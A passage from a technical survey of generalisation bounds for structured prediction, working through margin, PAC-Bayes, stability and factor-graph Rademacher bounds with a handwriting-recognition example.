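In the idealised task, q is 2, R_edge² is 2 (with eight images on seven edges, one edge carries two) and ρ is 1. The complexity term is then 2.08√K for eight-letter words and 2.13√K for sixteen-letter words. This growth can be compared with the growth in Collins's bound, but 2.08√K cannot be compared with his 4.7C because K and C are unspecified. Taskar and colleagues go further and call their bound independent of the number of parts when the training set is at least as large as some fixed multiple of the word length. Then ln l is at most ln m plus a constant, so it at most roughly doubles the ln m term,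 and a larger K can absorb the increase.

The comparison with Collins is a little generous, because the improvement comes partly from a better proof and partly from a more forgiving loss. On a word of l letters, exact-match loss can be l times as large as Hamming loss, so for an eight-letter word, a bound of 0.05 on the share of wrong letters gives a bound of only 0.4 on the chance of getting the word wrong.

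The theorem is also limited to Hamming loss, so it doesn't cover edit distance, for example. Taskar and colleagues state that it extends easily to factors over more than two parts, but they don't give that version. The number of edges per part matters more than the logarithms do. If a model linked every pair of letters in an eight-letter word, q would rise from 2 to 7, and the complexity term would be about three and a half times as large.

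### The handwriting and hypertext experiments

Taskar and colleagues tested the training method that the theorem motivates but did not compute the bound. On handwriting recognition, they compared two classifiers that label each letter separately, logistic regression and multi-class support vector machines, with two sequence models, conditional random fields and their own max-margin Markov networks. They averaged the results over ten runs.

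- With plain pixel features, the max-margin network's error rate per letter was 16% lower than that of the conditional random field. The two have the same features and the same chain, so the difference comes from the training objective.
- With a cubic kernel, which implicitly adds all products of up to three pixels, it was 45% lower than the conditional random field's and about 33% lower than that of the best earlier method.

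A conditional random field with the same cubic features would need about 350,000 weights for each letter, or nine million in all, which Taskar and colleagues judged infeasible. The margin bound, like the two-class one, does not depend on the number of weights, so the extra weights do not in themselves loosen it.

In the other experiment, they labelled web pages from four computer science departments as course, faculty, student, project or other, training on three departments and testing on the fourth. The baseline was a support vector machine that used only the words on each page. Relational Markov networks, an earlier method, add an edge between pages that link to each other and are trained to maximise the probability of the correct labels. Max-margin training of the same network cut the error by 40% compared with the relational Markov network and by 51% compared with the baseline.

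The theorem cannot explain this success. All the pages of one department form a single joint output, so m is 3, and the ln(1/δ) part of the complexity term alone is about √K at δ = 0.05. The theorem also applies only to the exact maximiser, but the link graph has loops, so Taskar and colleagues trained on a relaxed version of the problem and predicted with loopy belief propagation. A guarantee for such data has to use the many pages within each site, as later PAC-Bayes bounds that improve with output length did.

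### What structural SVMs added

Tsochantaridis and colleagues' 2004 and 2005 results on structural SVMs concern the training problem. They showed that the structural SVM penalty is never smaller than the task loss. Keshet, Maji and colleagues, in *Perturbation Models and PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, give the argument for the version that adds the loss to the score. The predicted word scores at least as high as the correct one, so its loss plus its lead over the correct word is at least its loss. The penalty is the maximum of that sum over all words, so it is also at least the predicted word's loss.

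They also proved that training is feasible. The problem has one constraint for every incorrect word that could be predicted for each training example, about 1.25 × 10^14 for the handwriting data. Their algorithm starts with no constraints. It searches for the one that the current weights violate most, adds it, solves the problem with only the constraints added so far, and repeats. The number of constraints it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of possible outputs.

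A low average penalty guarantees a low training loss for any loss function, including edit distance. Bounding the loss on new words requires a separate complexity term.

### Removing the number of outputs

Collins's open question had a partial answer by 2004. Zhang, in *Class-size Independent Generalization Analsysis of Some Discriminative Multi-Category Classification Methods*, studied a support vector machine that adds up the penalties max(0, 1 − v) over all wrong outputs, where v is the correct output's lead, instead of taking the largest. Suppose some weight vector w* gives every correct output a lead of at least 1 over every wrong one, for all data and not only for the training sample. Then, as the penalty on long weight vectors goes to zero, the expected exact-match loss of the trained predictor is at most

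$$\frac{\|w^*\|^2 M^2}{m+1},$$

where M is the greatest distance between the feature vectors of two candidate outputs for the same input. Neither N nor its logarithm appears, and the bound shrinks like 1/m, not 1/√m. In the idealised handwriting task it is 416/601, or 0.69, for 600 words, and 0.07 for 6,000.

The proof uses stability, meaning that the trained weights barely change when one example changes. Given m + 1 examples, it leaves out each one in turn, trains on the other m and tests on the one left out. Zhang shows that leaving out an example moves the weights by at most an amount proportional to that example's own penalty slopes, so the training objective bounds the total error on the left-out examples. Since all m + 1 examples come from the same distribution, the average left-out error equals, in expectation, the error of a predictor trained on m examples.

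The result holds on average over training samples, whereas Collins's bound holds with probability 1 − δ for the particular sample in hand. It also depends on the data being separable. If one letter in the idealised task is smudged so badly that all 26 readings score the same, 25 wrong words tie with the correct one, and each adds a penalty of 1. With two smudged letters, 675 wrong words tie. Taking the maximum instead of the sum would give a penalty of 1 in both cases. Zhang calls this overcounting a serious flaw of the method, because it brings the number of outputs back into the bound through the training penalties.

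Zhang's remedy is to replace the sum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which counts a single mistake at most (ln N)/p times, where p is a scaling factor. With p = 1 and no margin requirement, this is the standard objective of conditional random fields with a Gaussian penalty on the weights. Zhang proved that the expected loss of the trained model exceeds the best achievable penalised loss by at most M²/(λm), where λ is the strength of the penalty. To Zhang's knowledge, this was the first generalisation bound for that widely used method. A large number of outputs can still make the loss itself large, but it does not widen this gap. However, the bound applies to the logarithmic surrogate loss, and keeping that low does not always keep a graded task loss low.

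### Randomised predictors and the PAC-Bayes theorem

None of these bounds covers an arbitrary loss. David McAllester's 2007 theorem does, but only for a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each input word. Its proof uses the PAC-Bayes theorem, which Keshet and colleagues prove in three steps.

1. Fix a distribution P over weights, the prior, before looking at the data. For any fixed weights and any number σ > 0, the average of e^{σ(R − R̂_S)} over training samples is at most e^{σ²/8m}. This remains true after averaging over P, since P does not depend on the sample.
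2. Switch from P to the learned distribution Q, the posterior. The exponential is convex, so the switch costs at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities.
3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ.

Writing τ for 1/σ, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

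$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w) \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\hat R_S(w) + \tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac1\delta\right) + \frac{1}{8\tau m}.$$

With the best choice of τ, the last two terms become √((KL + ln(1/δ))/2m). This is the finite-class bound with KL in place of ln M. The two are equal if P is uniform over M predictors and Q always picks one of them. However, τ must be fixed in advance, so one can't plug in the best value afterwards. A standard variant without τ has √((KL + ln(m/δ))/(2(m − 1))) instead.

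The number of outputs does not appear in the theorem, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For structured prediction, the remaining problem is the training term, the average loss of a randomised predictor, which is hard to compute when there are 26^8 words. McAllester bounded this term using a margin condition. Honorio and Jaakkola, in *Structured Prediction* (2016), restate the theorem with a proof and correct a slip in one of its lemmas. The slip, which affects only a logarithm, was to count the features of one input instead of those of the whole training set.

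The scores are linear, and the features are counts, such as the number of letters read as t in which pixel 57 is black. There are V features (4,004 for the chain). The prior is a Gaussian with unit variance centred at zero. The posterior is the same Gaussian with its mean moved to αw, where α² = 2 ln(2mV/‖w‖²), so the KL divergence between them is α²‖w‖²/2.

- The noise in any one weight exceeds α with probability at most 2e^{−α²/2}. By the union bound, the chance that this happens for any of the V weights is at most ‖w‖²/m.
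- Otherwise every weight is off by less than α. Let H(y, y') be the Hamming distance between the feature counts of two words, the total amount by which the counts differ. The noise can then change the lead of y over y' by less than αH(y, y').
- Without the noise, that lead is α(h(x, y) − h(x, y')). So if h(x, y) − h(x, y') is greater than H(y, y'), the noise cannot make y' beat y.

Only words whose deficit is within their Hamming distance can do harm, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for all w,

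$$\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim Q}R(w') \le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{y'} L(y',y_i)\,\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y')\le H(y_i,y')\big] + \frac{\|w\|^2}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2\ln\frac{2mV}{\|w\|^2}+\ln\frac m\delta}{2(m-1)}}.$$

McAllester's margin, like that of Taskar and colleagues, grows with the number of differences, but the differences are in features rather than letters. This growth follows from the noise, whereas Taskar and colleagues built it into their definition of the margin. McAllester's bound has no unknown constant and applies to any loss and any set of outputs.

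The bound is less encouraging when worked through with numbers. Suppose the t in "standing" has 30 black pixels. Reading it as an l removes 30 counts from the features of t, adds 30 to those of l, and replaces two letter pairs with two others. The Hamming distance between "standing" and "slanding" is therefore 64, and "standing" must outscore "slanding" by more than 64 to avoid a penalty. Since each of the 64 counts changes by only one, the weights on them must have a squared length of at least 64. At ‖w‖² = 64, with 600 words and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.89. They pass 1 when ‖w‖² is a little over 80, which leaves almost no squared length for telling the other letters apart.

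The guarantee also applies to the randomised predictor, not to the one people normally run, which always uses w. However, the randomised loss is smooth in the weights, so it can be minimised directly. Keshet and colleagues draw random weights, make a prediction and use the resulting loss to estimate the slope. This works for losses such as word error rate in speech recognition, which do not split into a sum over parts and which make the search in structural SVM training hard. *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss* (McAllester and Keshet, 2011) proved finite-sample bounds for this randomised loss, which it calls probit loss, and for ramp loss, a tighter but non-convex relative of the max-margin penalty. The bounds suggest that probit loss converges faster, while ramp loss is easier to optimise on a given sample.

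### Sampling the wrong outputs

The maximum over all outputs in McAllester's training term is as hard to compute as inference. Viterbi can compute it for the chain under Hamming loss, but not for general graphs. Some dependency parsers from 2014 and 2015 avoided the problem by taking the maximum over a set of randomly drawn trees. Each draw starts with a random tree and makes small changes that raise its score until no change helps. For handwriting, this would mean starting with a random string and changing one letter at a time.

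Honorio and Jaakkola set out to explain why this works. The maximum over a sample is never larger than the maximum over everything, so the training term can only shrink. The danger is that the sample misses the harmful words and the bound fails. They proved that the bound still holds, with extra terms that shrink like (ln m)^{3/2}/√m, if the sample contains ½ max(1/ln(1/β), 32‖w‖²) ln m outputs for each training example. With ‖w‖² = 64 and 600 words that is about 6,550 words instead of 209 billion. The result depends on these assumptions:

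- A random draw has the maximum possible loss with probability at least 1 − β. This is easy to satisfy for handwriting, where a uniformly random word has all eight letters wrong 73% of the time.
- The feature differences between the correct output and a random one, each scaled so that its entries sum to 1 in absolute value, nearly cancel on average. The length of their average must be at most 1/(2√m).
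- The sampling distribution depends on the weights only through the order in which they rank the outputs. The greedy search described above satisfies this.
- Only a few weights are non-zero, fewer than about half the square root of V.

The cancellation assumption is the most questionable. Honorio and Jaakkola verify it for two extreme kinds of feature map, one in which each wrong output changes a single feature and one in which it changes all features equally. Both proofs require the training set to be at most a quarter as large as the number of features. The chain's feature map is neither kind. With 30 black pixels per letter and uniformly random words, the average has a length of roughly 0.03, but the assumption allows at most 0.02 for 600 training words. More data makes this worse, because the limit shrinks as m grows.

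The sparsity assumption would limit the chain to about 28 non-zero weights out of 4,004, fewer than the 64 that change when a t becomes an l. One of the extra terms also contains the logarithm of the number of outputs, which McAllester's bound had avoided. Even with only three non-zero weights, that term is already 1.8 for 600 words. The theorem therefore supports the idea of sampling but does not give a useful guarantee for a handwriting reader.

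The experiments are more favourable. Honorio and Jaakkola generated artificial data from a known linear model, with 100 training examples and 30 repetitions. They trained with either the full maximum or the sampled one, for 20 steps in both cases.

| Output | Test loss, full maximum | Test loss, sampled maximum | Training time, sampled as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed trees on 6 nodes | 61% | 56% | 10% |
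| Directed acyclic graphs on 5 nodes | 45% | 39% | 39% |
| Sets of 4 items out of 15 | 45% | 30% | 27% |

The sampled version was both faster and more accurate. Honorio and Jaakkola advise against seeing its objective as a faster approximation of the full one, since the full problem is often hard even to approximate. The test problems are tiny, and the losses are still high after 20 steps, so the table may partly reflect which objective makes quicker early progress.

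Later work extended the approach to other randomised predictors. Ghoshal and Honorio (2018), in *Learning Maximum-A-Posteriori Perturbation Models for Structured Prediction in Polynomial Time*, studied predictors that add random noise to the scores and return the highest-scoring output. They used Rademacher complexity to bound the expected loss, and gave a randomised algorithm that minimises the bound. Both evaluating the bound and running the algorithm take polynomial time. This matters because a bound with a maximum over all outputs can be correct but impossible to evaluate.

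Also in 2018, Bello and Honorio added latent variables, which are quantities missing from the training labels, such as where one letter ends and the next begins in joined-up writing. Maximising over outputs and latent values together requires a still larger search, which makes sampling more attractive. In the Purdue University doctoral thesis *Structured Prediction*, Bello describes the resulting bound for weights with Gaussian noise and argues that non-convex training objectives give tighter bounds on the randomised loss than convex ones.

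## How was the cost of a large label set reduced?

By 2007, no structured bound covered both the ordinary predictor, which outputs the highest-scoring label, and an arbitrary loss. Taskar and colleagues' bound covered the ordinary predictor only for Hamming loss, while McAllester's allowed an arbitrary loss but required a randomised predictor. In 2016 Cortes and colleagues proved a margin bound for the ordinary predictor that allows any bounded loss and any factor graph, but it grows with the square root of d, the number of configurations per factor. That square root is 26 for the handwriting chain, and it would be 133 if each factor covered three letters. Two papers from 2021 reduced the growth to logarithmic, and each also contains a bound in which d does not appear.

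### Measuring complexity on factors

Ordinary Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit one random sign per training example. A structured predictor computes many scores per example, so Cortes and colleagues toss a coin for every configuration of every factor of every example. Their empirical factor graph Rademacher complexity is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}^G_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{|F_i|}\,\sum_{f\in F_i}\,\sum_{y\in Y_f}h_f(x_i,y)\,\epsilon_{i,f,y}\right].$$

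Here F_i is the set of factors for example i, Y_f is the set of configurations of factor f, and each ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With 600 words, 7 factors per word and 676 configurations per factor, there are 2.8 million of these random signs. The complexity is high if one scoring function can match its factor scores to most of these signs. In binary classification, the definition reduces to ordinary Rademacher complexity.

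The training term of the bound is a margin loss. For an example (x, y) it is

$$L_\rho(x,y,h) = \min\Big(M,\ \max\Big(0,\ \max_{y'\neq y}\Big[L(y',y)-\frac{h(x,y)-h(x,y')}{\rho}\Big]\Big)\Big),$$

where M is the greatest possible loss. The correct word avoids a penalty only if it leads every wrong word by at least ρ times that word's loss. This is the max-margin Markov network penalty with a margin level ρ and a cap at M. Theorem 1 in the 2016 paper is that, for a fixed ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

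$$R(h)\le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L_\rho(x_i,y_i,h)+\frac{4\sqrt2}{\rho}\,\mathfrak R^G_m(H)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here 𝔑^G_m(H) is the factor graph complexity averaged over training samples. A second version replaces the margin loss with a capped form of the structural SVM penalty and multiplies the complexity term by M. So two training methods more than a decade older than the theorem minimise an upper bound on its training term.

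### Where the square root comes from

The proof starts from the fact that the margin loss is never smaller than the task loss. Symmetrisation then bounds the gap between the expected and average margin loss by twice the Rademacher complexity of the margin loss, plus the last term of the theorem. The proof can drop the cap at M because capping two numbers never moves them further apart. It then separately bounds the two remaining parts, the maximum over the wrong words and the score of the correct word.

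Both pieces require an answer to the same question: if the scoring function changes from h to h̃, how much can the score of any word change? Write Δ_f(y) for the change in the score of configuration y of factor f. Then

$$\max_y|h(x,y)-\tilde h(x,y)|\ \le\ \sum_{f}\max_{y\in Y_f}|\Delta_f(y)|\ \le\ \sqrt{|F|}\sqrt{\sum_f\max_{y\in Y_f}\Delta_f(y)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{|F|}\sqrt{\sum_f\sum_{y\in Y_f}\Delta_f(y)^2}.$$

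A word's score is a sum over factors, so it changes by at most the sum of the largest changes in each factor. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the √|F| in the definition of the complexity. The last step replaces the square of the largest change in each factor with the sum of the squares of all d changes. If all 676 scores of a letter pair change by the same amount, this overstates the change by a factor of √676 = 26.

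Cortes and colleagues need the last step because their main tool, a vector contraction lemma, measures changes by Euclidean length. Suppose a loss changes by at most μ times the Euclidean length of the change in a vector of scores. The lemma then limits how well the loss can fit one random sign per example to √2μ times how well the scores can fit one random sign per score. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, proved a similar result independently. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) extends it by applying any convex, non-decreasing function to both sides. In the structured proof, symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2, the two pieces contribute another 2, and the lemma contributes √2/ρ, for a total of 4√2/ρ.

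Theorem 2 evaluates the complexity for linear scores. Let Λ be the greatest allowed length of the weight vector and r the greatest length of the feature vector of any single factor configuration. If every example has the same graph, then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}^G_S(H)\le \Lambda r\,|F|\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

The best weight vector points in the direction of the signed sum of all 2.8 million feature vectors, each multiplied by √|F|. Because the signs are independent, the squared length of this sum is on average at most m|F|d × |F|r². This bound is exact when all the feature vectors have length r, so a more careful calculation at this step would not remove the d.

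For pairwise networks, Cortes and colleagues apply the theorem to the number of wrong letters and then divide by l, which gives a complexity term of 4Λr√(2k²/m)/ρ. The factor |F| cancels because the margin loss requires a lead of ρ for each wrong letter, as Taskar and colleagues' per-label margin did. The new bound depends more heavily on the size of the alphabet, with a factor of k where the 2003 theorem had only ln k inside a square root. But it covers edit distance and other losses, has no unspecified constant, and allows the graph to differ from one example to the next. It depends only on the graphs of the observed examples, so the set of possible outputs can be infinite.

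The dependence on d weakens if each feature is active in only a few configurations. If the absolute weights sum to at most Λ₁, the complexity is at most Λ₁r_∞√(s ln(2V))/m, where r_∞ is the largest entry of any feature vector, V is the number of features, and s counts how often the most frequently active feature is non-zero, with each occurrence weighted by |F|. (The proof has an extra factor of √2 that the theorem omits.) In natural language processing, a feature may mark one combination of words and tags, so it is active in a single configuration. Then s is at most m|F|², and the √d factor disappears.

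The chain benefits less because the neighbouring letter can be anything, so the weight that links a black pixel 57 to the letter t is active in up to 207 of the 4,732 configurations per word. This reduces 26 to about 5.4, but the logarithm, with the missing √2, multiplies that by 4.2, which brings it back to about 23.

### The tagging experiments

Cortes and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method, the voted conditional random field. They extended Theorem 1 to mixtures of scoring functions from several families, such as features that look at one, two or three neighbouring tags. Each family adds its complexity to the bound only in proportion to its weight in the mixture, so a model can use very complex features if it gives them little weight. The method therefore adds a penalty on the absolute weights to the usual training objective, and the penalty is heavier for more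 complex features.

They compared it with an ordinary conditional random field that penalises all weights equally. The task was part-of-speech tagging on ten datasets, with five-fold cross-validation. Five of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Sentences | Tags | Words wrong, ordinary | Words wrong, voted | Sentences with an error, ordinary | Sentences with an error, voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
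| Tamil | 600 | 14 | 22.50 | 19.82 | 92.00 | 89.83 |
| Twitter | 929 | 25 | 19.81 | 17.98 | 76.96 | 75.57 |
| Turkish | 5,635 | 32 | 11.69 | 11.28 | 61.15 | 59.63 |
| English | 16,622 | 17 | 5.51 | 5.51 | 44.32 | 44.40 |
| Chinese | 28,295 | 37 | 7.67 | 7.38 | 68.88 | 67.73 |

The improvement was statistically significant on every dataset except English and Dutch. It was largest on the two smallest datasets, where the share of wrong words fell by 12% and 9%, as expected if the penalty prevents overfitting. The voted models also had fewer non-zero weights. The comparison favours the voted method a little, because the ordinary model is the voted model with one of its two tuning parameters set to zero. Cortes and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They test the idea of penalising complex features more heavily, but not whether the gap grows with √d.

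### A lemma that would remove d

Cortes and colleagues claim that a second contraction lemma removes the dependence on alphabet size from all their bounds. The lemma takes the largest change within each factor and combines these changes across factors by their squares, so it stops just before the step in the chain of inequalities above that introduces d. It has one random sign per factor instead of d, multiplied by the score of a single configuration v. If v were independent of the signs, the complexity of linear scores would be at most Λr|F|/√m.

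The proof has a gap, however. It goes through the training examples one at a time, averaging over the random sign of one example while holding everything else fixed. For the last example, it finds two scoring functions that fit the signs best and sets v to the configuration on which they differ most. Those two functions depend on the signs of all the other examples, so v does too. At the next example, v changes with the sign being averaged over, so the same argument no longer works. The estimate for linear scores has the same problem, because the signs cancel only if the feature vectors they multiply do not depend on them.

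Later papers did not rely on the claim. Mustafa and colleagues describe the 2016 bound as growing with √d and leave open whether even logarithmic growth is necessary.

### Moving d into the sample

Mustafa and colleagues rely on the 2/ρ limit mentioned earlier instead of Euclidean length. It bounds how much the margin loss can change, given the largest change in any single output's score. To use it, they cover the class with a finite set of weight vectors, in the following steps.

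1. List the feature vector of every configuration of every factor for every training input. For the chain this gives 2.8 million vectors, the same ones that Taskar and colleagues' proof had to cover.
2. Choose a finite set of weight vectors such that every allowed weight vector agrees with one of them to within ε on the whole list.
3. Two weight vectors that agree to within ε on every factor agree to within |F|ε on every word, and their margin losses differ by at most 2|F|ε/ρ. The cover for factor scores is therefore also a cover for the margin loss.
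4. A theorem of Zhang from 2002 limits the logarithm of the number of weight vectors needed to about 36Λ²r²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of vectors on the list, up to some further factors inside the logarithm.
5. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard formula, adds up the cover sizes at all scales ε and converts them into a Rademacher complexity. This adds a factor of ln m.

Since d affects only the length of the list, it ends up inside a logarithm, much as it would if the learner had 2.8 million examples with one score each. Theorem 2 of the paper, for weights of Euclidean length at most Λ, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

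$$R(h)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L_\rho(x_i,y_i,h)+\frac8m+\frac{288\,\Lambda r|F|}{\rho\sqrt m}\,\tilde L+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

$$\tilde L=\ln m\,\sqrt{\ln\Big(2md|F|\Big[\frac{8\Lambda r m|F|}{\rho}+3\Big]+1\Big)}.$$

If each factor covers v letters, d is k^v. The 2016 bound then grows like k^{v/2}, and the new bound only like √v. This is an improvement for large factors, but not for the handwriting chain. With 600 words and Λ, r and ρ all equal to 1, L̃ is about 33, more than the 26 it replaces, and the constant in front is 288 instead of 5.7. The new bound is smaller only once d exceeds about 3.5 million, which requires factors covering at least five letters.

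Measuring changes by their maximum does not always give a logarithmic factor. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) proves a contraction inequality for general classes of functions with K outputs, measuring changes in this way. Its bound is the complexity of the most complex single output times a factor that grows roughly as √K. A factor this large is sometimes unavoidable, because a general class may be able to adjust each output independently. Linear factor scores all depend on one weight vector of limited length, so changing one score usually changes others. Mustafa and colleagues' proof needs this restriction to get a logarithmic factor.

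### Training that barely reacts to one example

Mustafa and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on d, using stability as Zhang's 2004 analysis did. The trained weights w_S minimise the average margin loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The proof bounds how far these weights can move when one of the m training examples is replaced.

Let κ be the greatest length of the feature vector of any complete output. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖². If the new weights differ from the old by a distance D, then the objective at the old weights is at least λD²/2 above its new minimum. But only one example in m has changed, so the difference is also at most 4κD/(mρ). Together the two limits give D ≤ 8κ/(mρλ), and the loss on any example changes by at most 16κ²/(mρ²λ). With a suitable λ, the expected margin loss R satisfies

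$$\mathbb{E}[R(w_S)]-R(w^*)\le\frac{4\sqrt2\,\kappa\,\|w^*\|}{\rho\sqrt m},$$

where w* is the best weight vector for the true distribution. The number of configurations never enters, because each score changes by at most κD. The guarantee is an average over training samples, whereas Theorem 2 holds with probability 1 − δ for the sample in hand. The right λ also depends on the length of w*, which the learner doesn't know.

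The proof also has a flaw, though it is easy to repair. It uses strong convexity, which requires a convex loss. Mustafa and colleagues argue that the margin loss is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex, but their loss is also capped at M, which can make it non-convex. For example, suppose M = 1, ρ = 1, and the correct output's lead over an output with loss 1 equals a single weight w. The capped loss is then 1 at w = −1, 1 at w = 0 and 0 at w = 1. If it were convex, its value at w = 0 would be at most ½, the average of its values at −1 and 1.

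Removing the cap restores convexity and leaves the factor 2/ρ unchanged, so the rest of the proof works. The repaired theorem applies to the ordinary max-margin penalty, which training software already minimises. Because this penalty has no upper limit, the best achievable value R(w*) may be larger than with the cap. Theorem 2 is unaffected because it does not need a convex loss.

The bound also depends on the size of the graph through κ. The feature vector of a complete word is a sum over all its factors, so κ can be as large as |F|r. If each letter image has length 1, for example, the feature vector of the candidate "aaaaaaaa" contains the sum of all eight images in the block for the letter a. That sum has length 2.8 if the images have no black pixels in common and 8 if they are identical. So κ replaces the factor |F| in Theorem 2 with something between √|F| and |F|. The bound can still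 depend on the size of the alphabet through ‖w*‖. In the idealised handwriting task, for example, ‖w*‖² equals the number of letters.

The same paper analyses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one random example at a time. More steps reduce the training loss but make the weights more sensitive to individual examples. In theory, the best balance is about m² steps, or 360,000 updates for 600 words, which gives the same 1/√m rate. This proof also assumes convexity, so it needs the same fix.

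Mustafa and colleagues believed their generalisation bounds were the first that do not depend on the size of the label set. Zhang's 2004 bounds already had that property, although they were for different surrogate losses.

### Faster rates

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√m. Li and Liu (2021), in *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Structured Prediction*, asked whether structured prediction could achieve a rate of 1/m, as some multi-class bounds do. They studied surrogate losses that depend on the scores only through the margin.

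For losses that change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the margin, they obtain a 1/√m bound that grows logarithmically in d, like that of Mustafa and colleagues. They present it as more general and apply it to the margin loss of Cortes and colleagues. For graded losses, however, that margin loss depends on more than the margin. Suppose again that "standing" leads "slanding" by 0.5 and "slandinq" by 1.2. With ρ = 1 and a loss that counts wrong letters, the penalty is 0.8. If the lead over "slandinq" rises to 2.2, the margin is still 0.5 but the penalty falls to 0.5. The bound still holds for this loss, because Mustafa and colleagues' argument directly uses the largest change in any score.

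The 1/m rate requires a smooth loss, one whose slope changes gradually, such as the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin)². Smoothness helps because a non-negative smooth loss has a small slope wherever it is close to zero, so predictors with low training loss have losses that vary little. For any fixed v above a certain threshold, Li and Liu prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss is at most the larger of

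$$\frac{v}{v-1}\,\hat R\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R+O\left(\frac{\beta|F|^2\ln^4 m}{m}\big(\ln m^2+\ln(|F|^2d)\big)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where R̂ is the average surrogate loss on the training sample and β measures how fast the slope can change.

The first expression limits the benefit of the fast rate. With v = 11 and a training loss of 0.2, the bound never falls below 0.22, however many words the learner sees. A larger v brings the factor closer to 1, but in standard proofs of this type it also multiplies the 1/m term. The best choice of v gives a gap of order √(R̂/m), so the rate is 1/m only when the training loss is close to zero. The logarithms also make the 1/m term larger. Ignoring constants, and even with a single factor of 676 configurations, it falls below Li and Liu's own 1/√m term only beyond about 3.4 billion examples.

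The squared hinge loss also depends only on the margin. It penalises a narrow lead over "slanding" as much as the same lead over "qqqqqqqq", so the fast rate comes with the drawback that the surrogate ignores how many letters are wrong.

### Does the label set really disappear?

Li and Liu's third theorem gives faster rates that hold with high probability, with no explicit dependence on d. In Mustafa and colleagues' proof, d entered only through the number of points on which the cover had to be accurate. Li and Liu remove d by assuming that the factor scores have a cover whose size does not depend on the number of points. How useful this is depends on which models satisfy the assumption and how much the cover's size adds to the bound.

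One version of the assumption lets the logarithm of the cover size grow like 1/ε^p, with p strictly below 2. Li and Liu's first example is the class of linear functions with weight vectors of bounded norm, but the theorem they cite for it gives p = 2, which is too large. Zhang's theorem for the same class also contains the logarithm of the number of points. This version therefore excludes the most common setting in structured prediction, although some kernel methods satisfy it.

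The other version does cover linear scores. If there are V features, the weights lie in the unit ball, and every factor's feature vector has length at most B, then the logarithm of the cover size is at most V ln(3B/ε) for any number of points. The complexity term becomes roughly V ln(|F|√m)/m, which doesn't contain d or k, although V usually depends on both.

For the chain, V is 128k + k², or 4,004, and the k² weights for letter pairs correspond exactly to the d configurations of a factor. V is therefore always larger than d, so a bound proportional to V grows at least in proportion to d. This is worse than the first theorem, where the dependence on d is logarithmic, and the bound again depends on the number of parameters. With 600 words, V/m is already 6.7 before this bound's logarithm is included.

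The same happens in multi-class classification, where Li and Liu describe their result as the first high-probability bound that does not depend on the number of classes. If each class has its own weights, V is the number of classes times the number of inputs. Li and Liu say their bound is tighter than the best earlier one if V ln√m is at most ln³(mc), where c is the number of classes. For a classifier of the 26 letters with 128 pixels and 600 examples, V ln√m is about 10,600 and ln³(mc) is about 900, so the condition is not met.

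The theorem's bound does not depend on the size of the label set if V stays fixed as the alphabet grows. Suppose a model compares a handwritten image with a printed template of each letter, using one weight per pixel to reward agreement. It has 128 weights whether the alphabet has 26 letters or several thousand characters, because it shares its weights across letters, just as the chain shares weights across words.

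### Neural scoring functions

Modern structured predictors usually compute their factor scores with a neural network. Theorem 1 of Cortes and colleagues covers these predictors because it holds for any class of scoring functions, but their explicit complexity estimates are for linear scores and mixtures.

Mustafa and colleagues sketch an extension in which a network computes the features and a final weight vector combines them into scores. The proof covers the set of networks and then, for each network in that cover, covers the final weight vector. The sizes of the two covers multiply, so their logarithms add. A ball in W dimensions can be covered by at most (3/ε)^W smaller balls of relative radius ε, so a network with W weights adds about W ln(1/ε) to the logarithm of the total size. The resulting bound is the linear bound plus a term of order √(W/m), up to logarithms that involve the norms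 of the weight matrices. For a small network with W = 100,000 weights and m = 600 words, √(W/m) is 12.9.

The bound's explicit dependence on d is still logarithmic, as in the linear analysis, but W can also depend on d. If the last layer of the network has separate weights for each configuration of a factor, W grows in proportion to d. Mustafa and colleagues note that bounds based on the norms of the weights could replace the parameter count. Such bounds don't grow directly with W, but they depend on the sizes of the weight matrices in every layer.

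Later papers have mostly applied these tools to new settings. *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (2022) uses factor graph complexity to bound the error of structured predictors with a verifier, a component that enforces requirements on the output. In handwriting recognition, a verifier could reject any string that is not in a dictionary. In 2023, Boll and Schnörr used PAC-Bayes to obtain a rate that also improves with the size of each example.

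*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) gives bounds for networks that label the nodes or links of a graph. The bounds require different graphs to be independent, but allow nodes within a graph to depend on each other. Their constant contains the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how much a layer can magnify a change in its input. For example, five layers that can each double a change contribute a factor of 32.

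*Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* analyses networks that mark the pixels of the most noticeable objects in a photograph. Common losses for this task give large objects more weight than small ones. The paper finds that, for losses that do not split into a weighted sum over regions of the image, weighting every object equally leads to a sharper bound.

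## Can one long output count as many training examples?

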